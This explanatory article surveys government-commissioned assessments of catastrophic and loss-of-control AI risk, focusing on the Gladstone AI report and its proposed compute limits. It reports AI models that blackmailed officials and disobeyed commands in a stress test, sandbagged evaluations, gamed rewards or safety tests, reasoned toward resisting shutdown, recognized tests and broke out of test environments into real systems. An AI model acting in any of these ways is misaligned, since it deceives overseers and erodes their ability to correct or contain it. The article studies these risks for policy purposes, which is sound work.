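# Government-commissioned assessments of catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

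## What governments asked about extreme AI risk, and how they tried to answer

Since 2022, governments have paid for, written or ordered reports on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Most concern frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Officials in the United States and the United Kingdom started much of the work, and thirty countries jointly commissioned one of the larger reviews. The writers include consultants, civil servants, intelligence officers, academics and professional model testers.

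Governments asked different questions about extreme AI risk. Some officials wanted to know whether AI makes a biological weapon easier to build, others how AI compares with nuclear war or a pandemic, and others what to do if a system stops obeying. The evidence also varied, from interviews with worried employees of AI companies to measured scores on laboratory tasks. Both can reach the public as "a government report", so anyone deciding what to believe has to look at the evidence and methods behind each one.

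### Catastrophe, weaponization and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Officials share no threshold for what counts as catastrophic, and each assessment sets its own. The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts, formally found in *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) that potential threats "can entail catastrophic risks". The finding describes a possibility and gives no probability.

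One route to catastrophe is weaponization, in which people deliberately use AI to carry out or enable an attack. For instance, a group that lacks the training to grow a dangerous pathogen might get step-by-step instructions from a model. The AI system does what its user wants in such cases, whereas loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Loss of control can be passive or active, a distinction that the House of Lords Library took from the International AI Safety Report when it briefed peers for a debate in January 2026.

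Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising oversight. An AI system's decisions may be too fast or too opaque to follow, staff may trust the system too much (automation bias), or competition may push an organization to automate more than it can supervise. For example, an electricity company might hand its switching decisions to an AI system because its rivals have done so. If the engineers approve whatever the system proposes and the experienced ones retire, after some years the company could have nobody who can run the grid by hand, even though the system never resisted human control.

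In active loss of control, the system itself undermines oversight. Somebody may have designed it to be hard to control, in which case weaponization and loss of control overlap. Or the cause may be misalignment, meaning that the system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. The House of Lords Library describes an experiment in which researchers placed autonomous models in a hypothetical company, gave them harmless business goals and put them under stress. Some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The researchers designed the situation to provoke trouble, so the experiment shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Another form of active evasion is "sandbagging", in which a system underperforms on tests to hide what it can do. This is a particular problem for governments, several of which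 now rely on tests.

### What official reports said before 2022

Officials had considered the risk of uncontrollable machines before and had mostly set it aside. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The report drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a call for comments. It described quite fairly the frightening scenario in which a sufficiently intelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until people can neither understand nor control the result and are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

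The council's Committee on Technology judged that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) was at least decades away. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" within twenty years. The committee thought history supported this view. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

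The National Science and Technology Council also claimed that the right policies for the near-to-medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. Governments should address today's problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer-term ones. If this is true, governments can choose these policies without settling how likely a catastrophe is. But the claim doesn't hold for measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, which the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed to the State Department in 2024.

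In January 2017, a report commissioned by the Defense Department's research office was blunter. The office had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, about the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for general AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) remarked that the "existential threats" attributed to AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It traced the fears to AGI, a small research area that the recent successes of deep learning might do little to advance. The report also separated two meanings of "autonomy": acting on a set of rules, however complicated, and setting one's own goals. It placed an unmanned vessel that tracks submarines and a sentry robot on the Korean border in the first category, and did not regard such weapons as even a small step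 towards the second. In support, it cited AI100, a panel of prominent AI researchers, which had found no machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own and expected none in the near future.

The appendix is less reassuring. The last of the Pentagon's four questions there was whether anyone could verify that such agents, with enough security and control built in, would do what people want. JASON replied that verification was "at present, immature". Elsewhere it explained that deep neural networks fail in ways for which engineers have very little intuition and even less established practice. The scientists therefore did not think anybody knew how to guarantee control. They thought that no existing machine could escape control in the alarming sense, and that this was reassuring only as long as machines stayed weak.

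Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for 2019. Its commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress and the President* (2021). They wrote it as a strategy for winning a technological competition, above all with China, and general AI is a small part of it. A January 2021 draft of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and said the United States should not shy away from working towards systems with more human-like capabilities. The draft treated general AI mainly as a goal. The commissioners worried more about weaponization, and the draft warned that reckless or unethical use of AI by rogue states, criminals or terrorists was becoming more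 likely.

Where the commission did discuss AI systems going wrong, it treated this as a reliability problem. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* covers false positives and false negatives, systems that become brittle at the limits of their competence, and operators who trust a machine too much or too little. It recommends testing, monitoring and human judgement. Over-trust is close to what later authors call passive loss of control, so the commission had identified part of the loss-of-control problem.

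All three reports relied on expert opinion about how far off general AI was. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* gives some evidence of how reliable that opinion was. It notes that in 2016, five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems able to write text almost indistinguishable from human prose.

### Whose view an assessment carries

These early reports also differ in who stood behind them, and the same differences run through everything that governments have published since.

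A subcommittee of officials from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, wrote the 2016 report. A senior committee concurred with the text, and the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer signed the covering letter. A report written this way comes close to what an administration thinks, though it may well leave out whatever the agencies could not agree on.

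Officials can also publish an assessment without committing the government to its conclusions. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Frontier AI* on 25 October 2023 to inform discussion at that year's AI Safety Summit, with a notice that the paper "does not represent government policy". The notice means that ministers had not adopted the paper's conclusions and were not bound to act on them. It does not mean that the department thought the conclusions false or that nobody had checked them. DSIT had sent the paper to a panel of outside experts that included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who has warned of extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

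For a commissioned report, the government chooses the question and pays for the work, and the authors sign the result. Officials don't have to agree with any of it. JASON's study was a commissioned report, and so was the action plan that Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, which journalists could easily mistake for the department's own view. The UK government commissioned the research organization RAND Europe to study emergency planning for loss of control. In the United States, a 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess global catastrophic risks, including AI, and RAND carried out the analysis. A 2023 presidential order directed DHS to examine AI and weapons of mass destruction. California's governor convened an expert panel on frontier AI. Thirty countries jointly commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led.

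A statutory commission such as NSCAI falls in between. Its fifteen members, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, had to agree with each other but not with the administration. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, they reached consensus on the final report, held five public plenary sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and withheld only classified material.

Secrecy affects intelligence assessments far more. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues its annual threat assessment on behalf of the intelligence agencies, which must coordinate the wording. They use estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which a word such as "likely" stands for a range of probability. The public sees the judgements, but the sources stay classified, so outsiders cannot check the judgements against them. Intelligence chiefs also give warnings that fall short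 of an assessment. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", he said, in a passage that the House of Lords Library reproduces. He told the public that MI5 was thinking about these risks but did not say how likely they were.

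The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models on set tasks and report the results. These results don't depend on people agreeing, although someone has to choose the tests. Testers often withhold details that would help an attacker, and the published results cover particular models at a particular date. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found improvement in some of the capabilities that a model would need to evade human control. It is harder to test whether a model would use them.

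| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK government | DSIT, with annexes | Research summary, workshops, scenarios | What can frontier AI do, and what might go wrong? |
| 2024 | US State Department | Gladstone AI | Interviews | How could advanced AI threaten national security, and what should the government do? |
| 2024 | US president | DHS | Expert consultation | Does AI make weapons of mass destruction easier to build? |
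| 2024 | US Congress, through DHS | RAND | Comparison of hazards | How does AI compare with other global catastrophes? |
| January 2025; second edition 2026 | Thirty countries | Panel under Bengio | Research review | What does the evidence show about capabilities and risks? |
| June 2025 | Governor of California | Expert panel | Research review | What should guide policy on frontier AI? |
| July 2025 | UK government | RAND Europe | Policy study | How should governments and developers respond to a loss of control? |
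| October 2025 | MI5 | Its director general | Official warning | Which threats does the UK face? |
| December 2025 | UK government | AISI | Model tests | How fast are risky capabilities improving? |
| Yearly | US Congress | ODNI | Intelligence judgement | Which threats does the United States face? |
| From 2025 | US Commerce Department | CAISI | Model tests | What can particular models do, and how secure are they? |

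### Why past frequencies do not settle the matter

People usually measure risk by counting past events. An insurer, for example, prices fire cover from records of thousands of fires in similar houses. None of these methods estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there are no recorded AI catastrophes to count, and their absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p*, because any higher value would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. About seventy years have passed without a catastrophe since researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, which puts the limit at about 4 percent a year. One may fairly object that the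 programs of 1956 could not have killed people on a mass scale, and that the count should begin with the chatbots of late 2022. Counting only those four years raises the limit to about 53 percent. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates of the risk, and the choice of starting date changes the limit more than tenfold.

Assuming a constant *p* is a bigger problem than having few years of data. Houses burn in much the same way from one decade to the next, but developers replace frontier models within months, give the new ones more to do and connect them to more of the world. A clean record with old models is therefore weak evidence about new ones. For extinction, the most extreme outcome, the record would always be clean because no one would survive to record it.

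Assessors can break the question into three parts for which some evidence exists: whether a system could evade control, whether it would try, and whether people would fail to stop it. Tests provide evidence on the first, experiments like the one in the fictional company on the second, and incidents and emergency exercises on the third. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an overall probability, but it also multiplies their errors. If each figure is three times too high, the product is 27 times too high.

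## Interviews with insiders: the evidence in the Gladstone report

The Gladstone report grew out of briefings on the risks of AI that Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, began giving US officials in 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that officials at many of the earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said a different team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021, the brothers found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, was willing to take responsibility for the subject.

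The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. It put out a tender in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the brothers' four-person company, Gladstone AI, won the $250,000 contract. Gladstone delivered a 247-page action plan on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later. The State Department did not respond when TIME asked what the bureau had decided.

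The bureau needed to know only whether AI was a plausible enough source of mass-casualty harm to deserve its staff's attention. Evidence could be good enough for that decision but too weak to justify the measures Gladstone went on to propose, such as a legal limit on computing power.

### Two hundred conversations

The argument and the proposals are in separate documents. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) described the technology, the companies and the risks. Mark Beall, the third author, had been a Defense Department official. The action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), followed nearly four months later. It drew on thirteen months of work and on conversations with more than 200 people, including government officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, specialists in computing and security, people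 from cloud companies and AI safety groups, and contacts inside the frontier laboratories, some of them informal.

In an interview for GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris explained how he and his co-authors chose whom to interview. They already knew who the field's main contributors were, and had spoken to many of them personally. They looked for every important body of informed opinion, including company leaders, worried researchers and people sceptical of AI risk. Inside the companies, they spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities teams. They also held workshops at which government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

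Interviewing insiders is a sensible way to find out which worries exist inside a secretive industry. It can't show how common a worry is, because people who are alarmed, or who know the interviewers, are more likely to talk. Hearing from sceptics helps only if readers learn how many there were and what they said. The plan's executive summary doesn't break down the 200 interviewees by employer or opinion.

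The authors shared excerpts from private conversations without naming the speakers or their companies, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One person described what the authors called a "lax approach to safety" that came from a wish not to slow down. Another said their laboratory lacked the means to contain an AGI, even though it thought AGI might be near. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory thought the laboratory was gaming its safety tests by adjusting a model to pass questions known in advance.

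Edouard Harris said in a Gladstone AI release that he began with "some skepticism towards regulating" the industry, until the insiders changed his mind. He could have been sceptical of regulation while already convinced of the danger, however, and he and his brother had been warning officials about AI for about a year before they won the contract. Their company also makes its money by briefing government employees on AI, and the plan recommends heavy spending on educating officials. Readers therefore have reason to look first at the parts of the case that others can check, which are mostly in the survey. Its argument about risk relies far more on published research than on interviews.

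### From a general-purpose model to a weapon

Harris and colleagues began their argument about weaponization by observing in the survey that the computing power used to train leading systems was growing about fourfold a year, and that larger models were consistently more capable. Developers could not predict which abilities the next increase would bring, or prove that a finished model lacked a particular ability. GPT-4, for example, could split a complex task into parts and delegate them to copies of itself, which its immediate predecessor could not do.

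Some of these abilities help attackers even if nobody intended them to. A model that learns to write software also learns much of what it needs to write malware. Adapting a model costs very little once a developer has paid to train it. Researchers spent about $600 on further training to turn LLaMA, a Meta model that had leaked online, into a chatbot that came close to ChatGPT on several tasks. Others found that further training costing less than a dollar could accidentally undo a model's safety training.

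An attacker can obtain a model that a company publishes, sells or fails to protect from theft, and publication cannot be reversed. The Gladstone report estimated that openly available models might trail proprietary ones of similar training compute by as little as nine months. Finally, it argues that people who want to do harm will use whatever becomes available, and it cites cases of malware, impersonation and election interference that had already occurred.

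The case for a biological weapons risk is weaker. According to the survey's executive summary, AI can already support "the re-engineering of biochemical compounds by untrained users". In the more cautious chapter on risks, models "may develop the capacity" to support a biological or chemical attack. The evidence given is that modified language models had shown some ability in chemical synthesis, but planning a synthesis falls far short of producing and releasing a weapon. The chapter also reports no trial of uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's success at a harmful task over the tools already available.

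### Why a capable model might resist control

The Gladstone report focuses on active loss of control through misalignment. It also considers a passive route, in which companies hand strategy and management to AI because it is more profitable, but calls its likelihood unclear. Harris and colleagues divide the task of preventing misalignment, known as alignment, into two problems.

Developers first have to find a training target that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, which is called outer alignment. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat ignored the race and circled, smashing into walls and other objects to collect points. In another experiment, people scored a simulated robot arm on whether it grasped a ball. The arm learned to put its hand between the ball and the viewer, so that it only appeared to hold the ball.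 Chatbots have a milder version of the problem. When people rate their answers during training, the chatbots learn that long, detailed answers score well, even if they are false.

A system may also fail to learn the target it was given, a problem called inner alignment. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Because the program had behaved perfectly in training, the researchers could only discover that it had learned the wrong target by moving the coin.

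The Gladstone report next discusses power-seeking. A system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have an incentive to resist shutdown and correction, even without fear or ambition. The report equates power with having many options, and cites experiments in which simple agents learned to seek positions that left the most options open. It concludes that a system which resisted correction and gathered resources without limit would "necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction" as a side effect. It expects this behaviour above some threshold of capability, but acknowledges that nobody knows where that is.

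By 2023 both alignment problems had experimental support, though much of it came from games and simulations. The weak point in the Gladstone report's argument is the step from these results to a system that seeks power. Such a system would have to pursue some goal persistently across many situations, and the report assumes this when it calls a language model an "optimizer". But training a model to score well on a metric does not make the metric its goal, as the report's own CoinRun example shows. The model may instead have learned habits that work in familiar situations, with no stable goal that more power would serve, or it may have learned a goal that nobody intended. The report is right that developers could not tell which, and that this is dangerous in itself. However, their inability to tell is better evidence that power-seeking is possible than that it will happen by default.

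### Competition between laboratories

Both dangers grow if developers take too few precautions, and the authors think competition pushes developers that way. The first company to build AGI may expect to take most of the profits, so each company has an immediate reason to train bigger models quickly and much less reason to pay for safety or security that brings in no revenue. Poor security makes it easier to steal a model and turn it into a weapon, and neglecting safety research leaves the alignment problems unsolved when capable systems arrive. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In the survey, Harris and colleagues quote a leaked Anthropic document which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

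The Gladstone report gives one reason for rivals to cooperate. A system that nobody can control endangers even its own developer, so hostile governments share an interest in caution. The prospect of weaponization, by contrast, encourages an arms race because weapons give an advantage to whoever has them.

Interviews are better evidence about competition than about alignment, because employees see what their managers reward. Since the Gladstone report, others have made the same complaint about competition under their own names. After leaving OpenAI, the safety researcher Steven Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble", as Fortune (2025) reported. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

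Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found existential safety the industry's weakest category, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI, and only five of the nine companies completed its survey. Companies do not always put competition first. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

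### The odds of a catastrophe in 2024

In December 2023 the authors asked "a handful" of frontier AI researchers to estimate "the chance we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Edouard Harris later described the poll in a social media thread, which the blogger Zvi (2024) reproduced in *On the Gladstone Report*.

These figures are startlingly high for a single year. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and the question was not limited to one year (Fortune, 2026). But the insiders may have been thinking of something much smaller. In the action plan, Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including" those that would lead to extinction, which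 sets no lower limit. One insider might have imagined a cyberattack that kills a thousand people, and another the end of humanity. The phrase "on a path to" is also ambiguous, since the world could be on a path to disaster years before anyone dies.

The poll shows that some people close to the work were seriously worried. It does not measure the risk, since the respondents had no past catastrophes on which to base an estimate either. It also included too few people to show what most of their colleagues believed.

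No AI catastrophe occurred in 2024. If the respondents meant a catastrophe within that year, this counts against the higher estimates, but only slightly. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the true chance was equally likely to be 20 percent or zero. A year without a catastrophe had an 80 percent chance in the first case and was certain in the second, so this person should lower the probability of the 20 percent figure from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44 percent. The same calculation for the 4 percent estimate gives 49 percent. Edouard Harris made a related point to TIME when he compared AI development to a game of Russian roulette in which players treat each survival as a reason to pull the trigger again.

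If the respondents took the question literally, the absence of a disaster in 2024 is even weaker evidence against their estimates, because the world might have set out that year on a path to one that has yet to happen. This makes the estimates almost impossible to refute, but also much less useful as forecasts. Naming a threshold, such as a thousand deaths, and a date would have avoided the problem.

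The survey contains a prediction that is easier to check. In November 2023, Harris and colleagues thought it "very likely" that within three years AI systems would show at least some of the capabilities that worried frontier researchers. Their examples were carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. In the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models got into real computer systems without authorization. This gives the forecast some support, but the break-ins were not catastrophic, and the prediction required only some of the capabilities to appear.

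### What anonymous testimony can establish

Zvi already agreed with most of the report, but thought its case would not convince an informed sceptic. Quotations alone are not enough because they don't show how common a view is. Suppose that only one employee in twenty thinks their company neglects safety. An interviewer who talks to sixty employees chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one such employee (1 − 0.95^60), and would meet three on average. Three alarming quotations could therefore come from a company where almost everyone is content or from one where almost everyone is frightened.

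The authors had good reasons to protect their sources. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many sources expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. The survey mentions concerns that company lawyers were preventing researchers from discussing catastrophic risks in their papers. CoinGeek reported criticism of OpenAI for non-disparagement agreements that put legal pressure on former employees. If insiders could not speak freely, their public statements probably made them look less worried than they were.

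These are reasons to withhold names, but they don't explain the missing numbers. The report could have stated how many laboratory employees were interviewed and how many raised each complaint, but neither the survey's main text nor the plan's executive summary gives these counts. Edouard Harris could also have published every answer to the December poll without identifying anyone.

Some of the claims, such as that a laboratory was adjusting its model to pass safety tests, need only one truthful witness, however many colleagues saw nothing wrong. A sceptic would want a document or a second witness to confirm the story, but a larger sample would not help much. Better evidence of how widespread the concern is came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. This doesn't show how many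 would have agreed in 2023, but by 2026 the worry had clearly spread beyond a handful of people.

### The security complaints

Outsiders can check the complaints about security more easily than the forecasts. In the survey, Harris and colleagues gave their own assessment that many frontier laboratories could not resist a sustained attempt by a foreign state to steal their technology. The action plan contains nearly the same sentence but calls this "the private judgment of many of their own technical staff", in a passage that TIME quotes. The plan adds that, without direct government support, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". Edouard Harris also reported a running joke at one laboratory that its security was so bad that the laboratory did more to advance the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries did.

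Theft matters because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the product of an enormous investment, and a thief who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. RAND calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels".

Later evidence mostly supports the claim that defences were weak. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in Situational Awareness that the leading laboratories measured their security against "random tech startups". His account is also insider testimony, so the companies' own documents are more useful. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 left protection against theft by states to a future security standard, so the company was not yet promising the protection that Gladstone's sources found missing. According to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*, Google DeepMind responded that it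 takes security seriously, which does not answer the specific complaint.

OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is relevant to the separate complaint about containment. According to the passage Alderson quotes, a monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was a failure to contain OpenAI's own agents, and it does not show whether a foreign spy could have stolen the model.

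None of these disclosures confirms the suggestion that someone may already have stolen frontier models. A competent spy would try to leave no trace, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Gladstone's sources were well placed to judge how their employers guarded the models, but they would not necessarily have known about a past break-in.

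## Limits on computing power: what the Gladstone report proposed and how it was received

If AI companies cannot protect their models from theft, and competition keeps them from slowing down, someone outside the companies has to intervene. In the action plan, Harris and colleagues argued that the US government should do so, starting with hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to count than ideas or lines of code. According to TIME, Harris and colleagues thought controlling the spread of this hardware might do more than anything else to keep the world safe from AI in the long run.

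### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues divide the plan into five "lines of effort". They worried that AI would advance faster than an ordinary policy process, so they began with steps the executive branch could take alone and left those that need new laws or treaties for later.

The first line of effort covers the next one to three years. The government would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose temporary safety rules on developers and create a task force to oversee them. It would also tighten control over chips and the rest of the supply chain. For example, it might tie export licences to on-chip technology that shows whether someone is using the chip for a large training run. According to Zvi, who reviewed the full text, the report names four laws that might give the president enough authority, including the Defense Production Act, but acknowledges that they might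 not apply. As a fallback, the government would ask companies to follow the rules voluntarily.

The second line of effort would prepare officials for an emergency. They would take courses on AI, agree on a list of warning signs and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. As part of this planning, they would work out how much advance notice the government needs, and regulators would set the limits on computing power accordingly.

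The third would pay for safety research, including work on alignment methods that would still hold for AGI, and for standards that developers would have to meet. In Zvi's summary, the report warns that testing would not be enough, because tests cannot cover everything a model might do, developers can manipulate the results, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently.

The fourth line of effort, which Gladstone expected to take at least four years, is the most ambitious. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), which could write rules and issue licences. Developers would need the agency's permission to train and deploy models above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Above a higher threshold, training would be illegal. TIME reports that the agency could raise this limit once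 there was enough evidence that the leading models were safe, or lower it if someone discovered dangerous capabilities in existing models.

Congress would also settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Developers would owe a duty of care. According to Zvi's review, this duty would cover accidental damage, intrusions into other people's systems and protection of the model's weights. The worst violations would be crimes. In an emergency the government could suspend licences or order a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

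The fifth line of effort extends the rules to other countries. An International AI Agency would check that governments complied, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply chain. These two aims conflict, because a country that the allies cut off from chips has little reason to accept inspectors. Zvi complained that the plan explained neither what China would gain by joining nor what would happen if it refused.

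### How the breakout timeline works

Harris and colleagues measure the strength of these controls by the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a model equal to the current best. Arms-control experts similarly estimate how long a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. A longer timeline gives a government more time to notice and respond. Harris and colleagues give the example of rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions.

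The following calculation shows roughly what such a target requires. It is an illustration with its own assumptions, not the Gladstone report's calculation. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, but much of that capacity is lost in a large training run. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives a utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. That makes about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. Eighteen months contain about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of chips needed is

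N = (2.1 × 10^25) / (4 × 10^14 × 4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 1,100.

A group with 1,100 chips would need 18 months, or nine months with twice as many. A regulator who wants 18 months' warning therefore has to monitor anyone with more than about 1,100 chips. If six months' warning is enough, the threshold rises to 3,300. Meta, with 16,000 chips, could finish in 38 days.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the same 18-month target requires about 370 chips after one year, 120 after two and 40 after three. Forty chips fit into five ordinary AI servers, which are much easier to hide than a large data centre.

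The threefold rate is an assumption, but single improvements have been that large. In the survey, Harris and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a more efficient way to run part of the design behind most language models, which made training up to three times as fast. They also point out that a new algorithm costs nothing extra to use once it is known. Faster chips would also shorten the timeline.

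A breakout timeline can hide this problem because it compares an actor with the current best model. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that the survey reported, a group with 1,100 chips would fall behind, and after one year it would need six years to match the new best model. But with algorithms three times as efficient, the same group could build a GPT-4 equivalent in six months. A regulator who looked only at the six-year figure would conclude that control was improving, but the six-month figure matters more if a GPT-4 equivalent is already dangerous.

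### Why a limit on compute loses force

A legal ceiling on training compute weakens for the same reason. Suppose Congress had banned training above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. With the same threefold yearly improvement in efficiency, by 2027 a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2024. To hold capabilities steady, FAISA would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, outlawing what had been legal the year before. The ceiling would also encourage developers to work harder on efficiency, since they could no longer improve their models by buying more chips.

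In a passage quoted by TIME, Harris and colleagues conceded that controlling the spread of advanced AI through computing power "could ultimately become impractical". They suggested that FAISA might look into blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they accepted that this might harm the US industry and prove unfeasible. Much of this research comes from outside the major laboratories, so the agency would have to police universities and small groups as well as a few large companies.

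In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risk changes sharply at any particular amount of compute. The limit Gladstone proposed could be useful even if it doesn't, as long as larger models tend to be more dangerous. Similarly, speed limits are useful even though no single speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving. But as algorithms improve, compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do, and a regulator who relies on it will increasingly require licenses for harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

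Compute limits can therefore delay AI development but cannot provide lasting control. This fits the order of the plan, in which the government uses the delay to build up its own expertise and safety research. Whether the limits are worth their drawbacks depends on how much that research achieves before they stop working, and nobody can predict how long the research will take.

### The four tiers

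The full action plan includes an example with four tiers of training compute. According to DailyAI, Gladstone made the text available on request, so many people will have seen the numbers in someone else's summary. The table gives the lower bounds that commentators reported and the alternatives Zvi suggested.

| Tier | Lower bound in the example (FLOP) | Consequence, as Zvi describes it | Lower bound Zvi suggested (FLOP) |
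|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Developers may publish the weights | None |
| 2 | 10^23 | Developers must check the model's capabilities | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^24 | Developers must protect the weights | 10^25, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | 10^25 | Too risky to develop for now | 10^27, more likely 10^28 |

A model could also enter tier 3 by scoring 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. This rule partly addresses the problem that algorithms keep improving, since it would catch a model that was capable despite its small training run. It also gives developers a reason to make their models do badly on the exam.

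The tiers were strict by the standards of the time. In the Gladstone example, training would be prohibited from 10^25 FLOP. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in his newsletter that the European Union's AI Act required companies to report models from that same level, while the Biden administration's 2023 order required reports only above 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher.

Zvi liked the structure but thought the thresholds were far too low. An outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute already put it in tier 4, and Google's Gemini Ultra belonged there too. The government would have to either take these models off the market or exempt them while banning new ones like them, which would give their owners a permanent monopoly. Zvi also expected such limits to drive AI development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China.

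Ben Brooks, listed in a Stability AI filing as its head of public policy, also criticized the thresholds. Stability AI publishes open models, so Brooks had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Edouard Harris replied that both critics had misunderstood the numbers, which were "only examples for illustration", as the report stated in several places. He said they showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the principles the report did recommend, and that any fixed number might be out of date by the time officials had digested the report. Zvi accepted the correction, but thought that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, and that the authors should have used figures they would actually choose.

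Harris was right that the report did not recommend these particular thresholds. But it did recommend a ceiling, and an example worked out from its principles is a fair test of them. A regulator who wanted the same 18 months of warning and made the same worst-case assumptions would arrive at similar numbers. Critics could reasonably doubt a method that would ban models already in wide use, though Gladstone could reasonably answer that a regulator was free to settle for less warning.

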